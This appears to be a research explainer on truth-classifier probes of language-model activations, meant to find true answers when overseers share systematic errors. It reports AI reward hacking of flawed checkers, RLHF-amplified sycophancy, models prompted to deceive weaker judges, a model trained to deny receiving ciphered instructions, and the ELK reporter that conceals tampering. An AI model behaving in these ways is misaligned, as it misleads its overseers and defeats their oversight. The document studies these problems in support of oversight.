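# Using what a model internally represents as true to choose truthful answers when its overseers are systematically wrong

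## Why consistent errors by overseers are hard to correct

A truth classifier is a small statistical model that uses the internal activity of a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate whether a statement the language model is processing is true. Researchers study these classifiers because of a weakness in how developers train language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then shape its answers using an overseer, a person or weaker model that judges which answers are good, and those judgments determine which answers are selected or rewarded.

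Scattered mistakes by overseers do little harm, but overseers repeat a systematic error on the same kind of question, so asking more of them does not remove it. Training on their judgments then rewards the false answer.

### How judgments become training

Developers usually turn judgments into training through preference learning. An overseer sees a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives every answer a number r, so that the numbers reproduce the overseers' choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B at

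1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 in favour of A gives about 73%. Developers can then generate several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward, or train the language model itself to produce high-reward answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the idealised result of RLHF, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

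That formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose a model gives a true and a false answer to some question equally often, and β is 5. If overseers favour the true answer but make random mistakes in 20% of comparisons, the reward gap is 1.39 in favour of the true answer, and the trained model gives that answer more than 99% of the time. Now suppose the overseers share a misconception and pick the false answer in 60% of comparisons. The gap is then only 0.41, but it favours the false answer, which the trained model gives 88% of the time. The random mistakes shrink the reward gap without changing its direction, while the shared misconception reverses it and training amplifies the overseers' mild preference for the false answer.

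Experiments with deliberately flawed graders show the same asymmetry, with complications. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on decimal sums, using an automatic checker that passed or failed each answer. The models began at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% under a flawless checker. Flipping verdicts at random slowed learning, but accuracy ended at a similar level. Accuracy also recovered when the checker systematically rejected correct answers in one format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

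Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One that passed any answer containing the word "Certainly" left a model stuck below the level it could have reached. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and attach an arbitrary number as its result. A third checker passed answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was passing nearly everything, so the models had little left to learn from.

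The checker's error rate before training did not predict these results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse final result. The experiments used artificial errors and an arithmetic task, so the exact outcomes may not carry over to human preferences. The mechanism probably does, because a model in training can learn to exploit any pattern in its overseer's mistakes, and random mistakes have no pattern.

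### Why more overseers do not help

Taking the majority answer of several overseers can reduce errors if the overseers err independently. If five overseers each independently err on 20% of questions, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err, which happens with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 5.8%. With twenty-five such overseers, the probability falls below 0.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes this effect.

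Suppose instead that the five judges share one misconception, which covers 20% of the questions, and make no other errors. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the majority is now wrong on 20% of questions, and adding more judges who share the misconception doesn't reduce that. The judges also all agree on every question they get wrong, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will keep those incorrect labels.

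Real panels fall between the two cases. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ however large the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.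 The models' answers to some of those 51 may be defensible, since people often disagree about such sentences and the sample deliberately included many contested ones.

Better judges also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from competing companies, on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model chose correctly on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, but it could not expose the remaining mistakes. Pooling all six of the frontier models tested with five weaker open models produced a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right slightly less often,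 at 91.5%.

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to fifteen models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors also affect grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves.

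### Evidence that overseers prefer false answers

Human judges miss factual errors fairly often, even in controlled comparisons. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this using pairs of long, similar answers, with one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, planted in one answer of each pair. Three annotators compared the answers and declared a tie in 18% of cases. In the rest, they agreed with the known truth 76.83% of the time, so they preferred the answer with the planted errors in nearly a quarter of decided comparisons. This average doesn't show whether the annotators missed the same errors.

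Other work suggests that human errors lean in particular directions. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives examples from a widely used preference dataset in which annotators preferred wordy or misleading answers to accurate ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two such datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was directional, though its evidence concerns ratings of harm rather than of fact. One plausible cause is that annotators work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that any bias those conditions produce may affect all annotators at once, so checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

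The best-documented bias among overseers is towards sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people favour answers matching the user's views even after allowing for how truthful the answers are. Shapira and colleagues have since tested whether reward models also favour such answers. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance a line suggesting the wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses earned the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-reward response from larger sets of candidates made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Because the researchers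 instructed a model to write both kinds of response, the 30–40% figure does not estimate how often a deployed chatbot is sycophantic.

Replacing human judges with language models may worsen the bias toward sycophantic responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as evaluators chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

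Overseers' errors can be even harder to correct when the model is more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary RLHF can produce a model that misleads its human evaluators. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested model judges instead. They instructed some copies of a language model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then had smaller models score the answers. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores identified honest answers less accurately than random guessing would. The models were small by current standards, with judges of at most 7 billion parameters, and the deception came from a prompt. But the result still matters because judges that do worse than chance reward deceptive answers, and more data can't average out that error as it can random noise.

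Trusted examples, questions on which the overseers' labels are known to be right, would help with these problems. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to find mistakes that judges share. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at one training step in ten mostly rescued the models that had stalled, although the collapsing model needed it at every second step. Both remedies require correct labels for the kind of question the overseers get wrong, but trusted examples are usually easy questions.

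### Lies and mistakes

A model that gives a false answer may or may not represent the correct one internally, and everything that follows depends on the difference. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it contains nothing the model itself believes false, whether or not it is correct. A lie is a statement that the model generating it believes to be false. This is the definition that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, adopt, and unlike the everyday word it requires no intent to mislead. The four combinations are easiest to see with a question about the capital of Australia:

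| | The model believes it is Canberra | The model believes it is Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| **It answers "Canberra"** | Truthful and honest | Truthful, but a lie |
| **It answers "Sydney"** | False, and a lie | False but honest: a mistake |

"Believes" is shorthand here, and researchers need a way to test for it. Wang and colleagues look for evidence that the model has the knowledge it misreports, such as correct answers once they remove the pressure to lie. In one of their settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the wording is neutral but incorrectly when the wording implies that the user means to do harm, so ignorance cannot explain the wrong answer. In another setting, they trained a model to obey instructions written in a cipher and to deny that it had received any. An overseer who cannot read the cipher cannot check the denial, but the model's obedience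 shows that it can read the instructions.

A model trained on systematically wrong judgments might come to represent the overseers' misconception as true, or it might still represent the correct answer as true but give the answer that earns reward. Reading the model's internal representations could recover the correct answer only in the second case.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, a list of typically several thousand numbers called activations. During training, these numbers take on whatever roles help the model predict text; engineers don't assign their meanings. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight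 and adds up the results to produce a score. Researchers set the weights from examples without changing the language model. A truth classifier is a probe trained to separate true from false statements, and its output for an answer is that answer's truth score. "Lie detector" is a broader term for any classifier, of text or of activations, that scores how likely a response is to be a lie.

A lie detector flags responses that score above a chosen threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. If 10 of 1,000 responses are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 8 lies and about 50 honest responses, so most of its flags are wrong. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that the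 detector scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

The proposal for questions where the overseers' judgment fails is to generate several answers, compute a truth score for each from the model's activations, and then select the highest-scoring answer or use the scores to label training data. First, this requires that the model represent the right answer, since a probe can only recover what the activations contain. Second, the overseer must be able to find that representation without labels for the questions that matter. Wang and colleagues apply this restriction in their tests by training probes on generic true and false statements but never on labelled examples from the settings under test. The second condition is harder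 to verify, because a classifier that had only learned to predict the overseers' verdicts would look as accurate as one that tracked the truth on every question the overseers get right.

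## How a truth classifier is built from activations

A developer first records the language model's activations, then fits a truth classifier to them in one of two ways. The first is to label some statements as true or false and hope that the classifier also works on questions nobody has labelled. The second uses no truth labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

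### Recording the activations

Most studies begin with short, uncontroversial statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They chose facts the models very probably knew, so that the models' ignorance would not affect the results. To classify answers, a researcher joins each question to a candidate answer and treats the combined text as a statement.

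The classifier normally uses just one of the activation vectors that the model computes for a text, taken at the final token and a single chosen layer. In chatbot models, the activations at each token reflect only the text up to that point, so only those at the final token can reflect the whole statement.

Marks and Tegmark tested where LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, holds information about whether a statement is true. They gave it a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and left the model to label it TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced the activations at one token and layer with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards TRUE. Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt,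 where the model produces its answer. They built their classifiers from activations at the full stop. Activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, for instance all those ending in "China", whether true or false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way that learning to predict text can lead a model to separate true statements from false ones along a single direction. In the toy model's training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so registering whether the earlier text was true helps the model predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts in a few training steps but took much longer to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models supported this account, though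 it may not be the only one.

### Fitting a direction with labels

Call a statement's activation vector h. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the numbers in h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, where the loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights so that the classifier depends less on quirks of its training examples. Since w has as many entries as h, it also describes a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

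A simpler method, difference in means, requires no optimisation. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The truth score of a new statement is w·h, usually with the overall average subtracted from h first so that zero marks the boundary between true and false.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a researcher recorded them for two true and two false statements:

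| Statement | Activations | Score with difference in means, w = (4, 0) | Score with logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones average (−2, 0), so difference in means gives w = (4, 0), which puts no weight on the second number. Logistic regression with a weak penalty on large weights gives a multiple of (1, −1), because that direction leaves the widest gap between the nearest true and false statements. Both methods classify all four statements correctly.

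Difference in means and logistic regression disagree about a new statement with activations (1, 3). Difference in means scores it 4, classifying it as true, while logistic regression scores it −2, classifying it as false. Within each group of training statements, an influence unrelated to truth raises or lowers both activations together. If the new statement is false and this influence is unusually strong, its activations could be (−2, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (1, 3), and logistic regression is right. If the statement is true but comes from a new topic that raises only the second activation, they could be (1, −1) + (0, 4) = (1, 3), and difference in means is right. Logistic regression has learned to cancel an influence in the training data, which helps only if new data contain the same influence.

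Marks and Tegmark connect the two methods with a correction. They multiply the difference in means by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that records how activations vary within the true and false groups. This gives less weight to directions that vary a lot regardless of truth. They apply the correction only when the new statements resemble the training data.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, measured the same trade-off in real models. They fitted logistic regression to activations from a model judging answers with "Yes" or "No", then applied it to activations from the model judging with "A" or "B". With a very strong penalty on large weights, which pushes logistic regression towards difference in means, AUROC was 0.82 in the original format, 0.81 with letters and 0.80 with the letters swapped. With the weakest penalty they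 tried, it was 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62. A moderate penalty gave the best AUROC in the original format, 0.84, but some of that gain came with lower AUROC in the other formats.

### Early results with labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small nonlinear network on a language model's activations for true and false statements and tested it on topics absent from its training data. The network was 60–80% accurate, depending on the topic. Asking the language model itself, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave at most 56% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

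Marks and Tegmark obtained better transfer with linear classifiers on larger models. In both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, classifiers trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so shared wording can't easily explain the transfer.

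An accurate classifier may still rely on a feature that the model never uses. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the altered statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. With directions fitted to statements about cities and their negations, difference in means scored 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.33, although the two classified about equally well. On the larger model, the scores were 0.81 and 0.61.

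However, a direction can score well on this test even if it classifies truth poorly. One such direction, fitted to likely and unlikely continuations of nonfactual text, scored 0.70 on the smaller model. The test used statements about Spanish words, where true sentences are also much more likely than false ones, so the direction could change the model's answer by tracking likelihood.

### Contrast-consistent search

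A classifier trained on labelled statements is useful here only if it also works on the questions that overseers get wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a classifier on those questions without labels.

The method turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the same question followed by "No". The activations of the two texts differ for two reasons: they end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, CCS normalises the two groups separately:

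h̃(x⁺) = h(x⁺) − μ⁺ and h̃(x⁻) = h(x⁻) − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts. Whatever the word "Yes" adds to every text disappears in the subtraction. The effect of truth remains because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

CCS then converts each normalised vector into a probability p with the same formula as logistic regression. Without labels it can't compare these probabilities with the right answers, so it chooses w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all contrast pairs:

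(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency. If "Yes" has a 90% chance of being true, "No" should have a 10% chance, and the term grows as the two probabilities depart from a sum of 1. The second term measures confidence and is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Three cases show why CCS needs both:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
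|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.65 |

The loss needs both terms, because a classifier that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy the consistency term, and one that called every text false would satisfy the confidence term. Burns and colleagues ran the fitting procedure from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and chose "Yes" if the average was above 0.5.

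"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, sorting news by topic, reading comprehension and common sense. In many of these tasks the "true" answer is the right label for a text, so only some of the results concern facts about the world. The averages below leave out one model because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

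| Method | Uses truth labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with its answers balanced between the two options | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as asking the model. But logistic regression was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than CCS, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

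Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurdly wrong answers to other questions. This barely changed most models' accuracy, but that of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 83.8% with the misleading text and 82.1% without it. This is only limited evidence that UnifiedQA represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have disrupted the model's output without leading it to imitate falsehoods. CCS also stayed accurate only when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. With activations from the part that generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to the model's own.

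### The top principal component and the missing sign

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which averaged 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS. It computes the difference h̃(x⁺) − h̃(x⁻) for each of the same normalised contrast pairs. If the model represents truth along some direction, these differences should point one way when "Yes" is correct and the opposite way when "No" is, so they should be widely spread along that direction. The method finds the direction of greatest spread, known as the top principal component, and splits the questions by whether their differences are positive or negative along it.

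Both methods can sort answers into two groups along a direction, but neither identifies which group is correct, so a developer who guessed wrong would select the false answers. In CCS, probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" have a loss of 0.01, and so do 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No". A principal component has the same problem because differences have the same spread along a direction and its opposite.

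Burns and colleagues tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the two groups and reported the higher accuracy. That choice uses the test labels, and it means that even a useless classifier can't score below 50%. They also describe a way to work out which group is true without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. If the classifier handles "and" correctly, the group that the joined statement falls in is the false one.

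In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, a study of models trained to make errors in certain contexts, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used labelled examples to decide which end of a direction meant "true". They reversed the direction if its AUROC on those examples was below 0.5. Trusted examples could be used for this, since there are only two options. But this small amount of supervision can account for a large share of a classifier's success. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Roger that some random directions reach a high AUROC once their sign is fixed, so they included random directions as a baseline. Fixing the sign also does not show that the direction represents truth, because a label-free method can instead find a direction for any other property that differs consistently within contrast pairs.

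### Choosing the layer

Each layer yields a different classifier, and a developer has to choose between them without labels for the questions that matter. One approach picks the layer where the variance between the average activations for true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found a clear peak at layer 12, counting from zero, in the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B. In the older Llama-2-7B, it found a peak for only one of six topics.

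Mallen and colleagues proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule. It selects the first layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the best result at any layer, measured on held-out examples of the same type as the training data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the cutoff is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. With successive layers at 0.70, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.90, the rule selects the third. If no layer qualifies, which happens only when all of them do worse than guessing, the rule falls back on the middle layer. Mallen and colleagues preferred an early layer because classifiers from middle layers carried over to new contexts more reliably than those from late layers.

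A classifier fitted at an early layer can also fail on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the classifiers were nearly perfect on other statements of this type. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A developer who applied the Earliest Informative Layer rule to plain statements alone would probably choose one of these layers. Including negated statements among the held-out examples would expose the mistake.

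Late layers have a different problem, because they increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Jang and colleagues fitted a classifier while models judged answers with "Yes" or "No", then negated the question, so that "No" meant the answer was correct. Halfway through the models' layers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.786 on the original question and 0.783 on the negated one. Nine-tenths of the way through, it was 0.813 on the original but only 0.632 on the negated one.

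Middle layers avoid both problems for simple facts, but Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in much later layers for arithmetic than for facts about cities. At layer 12, where Bao and colleagues found the clearest separation for factual statements, a classifier trained on single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on other sums.

### Negation and logical form

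A classifier that tracks truth should give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" opposite scores. Early classifiers often failed to do this. Marks and Tegmark suggest the reason is that true plain statements about cities pair a city with its own country, so a classifier fitted only to plain statements can't distinguish truth from association. Inserting "not" reverses the truth of the statement but leaves Paris paired with France. Fitting the classifier to both kinds of statement lets it separate the two, because association predicts truth in the plain statements and falsehood in the negated ones. Classifiers transferred better when Marks and Tegmark added the negated statements.

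*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure with two directions in the activations. The general direction tracks truth whether or not a statement contains a negation, while true and false statements swap places along the second direction when they are negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two directions changes across layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, the layer studied in *Truth is Universal*, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The two-direction account seems to describe an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

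Bao and colleagues tested whether the problem lies in the classifier or in the language model. They used eight Llama models and six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors. For each topic they trained four types of classifier, three linear and one nonlinear, on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Models | Topics on which classifiers handled negation |
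|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Among the more capable models, the type of classifier made almost no difference, which suggests that the language model was the limiting factor. But the success criterion is lenient, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being almost useless. The choice of layer could also explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general direction only as strong as the one that flips, so a later layer might have done better.

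The separation between true and false statements comes largely from the model's trained weights. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real weights, classifiers trained on single statements also did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three of the topics. They also generalized to multiple-choice exams and trivia. When Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each trivia question, 55.29% of the answers were correct. Among the 80% of answers that the classifier scored as probably true, 64.06% were correct.

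Truth classifiers perform much worse when checking a statement requires several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A classifier trained on these claims reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of just two cities, which a model can check without counting, reached 0.57 on the five-city lists. A classifier trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may handle more steps. But the failure matters because overseers are most likely to need help with questions that take many steps to check.

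The prompt also changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before factual statements, the best direction in some layers was almost perpendicular to the best direction without the question. But the question helped some classifiers transfer to factual statements. Classifiers trained on single-step sums rose from an average AUROC of 0.96 to 1.0, and classifiers trained on two-step sums, which had transferred poorly without the question, reached 0.96.

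### Removing the effect of instructions

If instructions change a model's activations in a regular way, a developer may be able to find that change and remove it. Jang and colleagues published a method for doing this in October 2026. In their main experiments, a model answers questions from mathematics, general-knowledge and science datasets, then judges whether each answer is correct. They fitted a truth direction w by difference in means, using labelled answers and the instruction to reply "Yes" or "No".

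Next they recorded the activations for the same answers under other instructions, such as replying with letters or full sentences. Subtracting one set from another cancels whatever depends only on the answer under judgment and leaves the effect of the instruction. Jang and colleagues also included pairs of plain and negated questions from other tasks. They then found the few directions along which these differences vary most, typically eight, and removed them from w:

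w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

The columns of E are the directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In two dimensions, if w = (4, 3) and the instruction affects only the second number, E contains the direction (0, 1) and the formula gives (4, 0), so changing the instruction doesn't affect the score.

Jang and colleagues evaluated the result on instructions they had not used to find these directions. Besides correctness, the tests covered whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe. The table gives AUROC for the original direction, the isolated direction, and a direction fitted with labels under the new instruction.

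| Task and new instruction | Original | Isolated | Fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Whether a statement follows, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
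| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Removing the isolated direction recovers nearly all of the benefit that a new set of labels would provide. Removing random directions, or those along which activations vary most, did not. The search for the instruction's effect uses no labels, but the original w still depends on labelled answers, and the procedure cannot correct a systematic error in them. The experiments cover only two-way judgments with short replies, by models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

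In another test, Jang and colleagues replaced the correctness labels with the model's own "Yes" or "No" verdicts on the ordinary question. They read the activations while the model answered the negated question, using only cases where its two verdicts contradicted each other. The isolated direction still predicted the verdict on the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953, so the model's internal assessment apparently stayed the same while its stated answer changed.

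## What a truth classifier may have learned instead of truth

A truth classifier can be right about every trusted example without tracking truth. On easy questions, the true statements are usually also the ones that the overseer would call true and the ones that the model would assert. Labelling statements by any of these three properties gives the same labels, so the labels can't determine which property the classifier learns. The difference appears only when a developer uses the classifier on other statements:

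| Stage | Statement | Is it true? | Would the overseer call it true? | Would the model say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting | "Paris is in Australia" | No | No | No |
| Use | "This program has no bugs", about a program with a bug that the overseer can't find but the model reports | No | Yes | No |
| Use | The same statement, but the model has learned to say what the overseer approves | No | Yes | Yes |
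| Use | "The door is locked", from a model told to lie to an overseer who can see the open door | No | No | Yes |

A classifier that learned truth rejects all three statements in use. One that learned the overseer's verdicts accepts the faulty program both times, and one that learned to predict the model's output accepts the lie about the door. When training has taught the model to repeat the overseer's errors, both of these classifiers fail on the statements the overseer gets wrong, which is where a developer most needs a truth classifier.

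### Two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they end with a fake diamond or a doctored camera feed. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a second component, the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

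Two very different reporters would do perfectly on the obvious training set, which is simple cases where people are sure what happened. The direct translator expresses in human terms what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. If a plan involves tampering that no person could detect, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

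Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, but they want a method that works in the worst case.

A truth classifier could detect what people believe instead of what the model itself represents as true. A language model learns to predict what people write, which is easier if it represents their beliefs. Truth classifiers are very simple, and a linear one can't simulate a person by itself, but it could use the model's existing representation of those beliefs.

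### When correct feedback produces honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns the argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, an agent's decisions and the reward, and arrows showing which variables affect which. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

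In this setting, an answer y about a variable Y is honest if y is the value the agent considers most probable given what it observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

Here Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers are the same if the agent has both the information and the capability to infer the answer. Its best guesses are then always correct, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones.

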